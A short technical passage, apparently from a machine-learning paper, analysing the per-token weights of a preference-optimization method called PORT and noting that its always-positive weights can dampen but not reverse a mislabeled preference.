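PORT's weights stay between 1.11 and 2.02, so the largest is less than twice the smallest. All of them exceed 1, so part of the gain could come from scaling up every token's term, much as a larger $\beta$ would. Because the weights are always positive, PORT can weaken the effect of a reversed preference relative to others but can't correct its direction.
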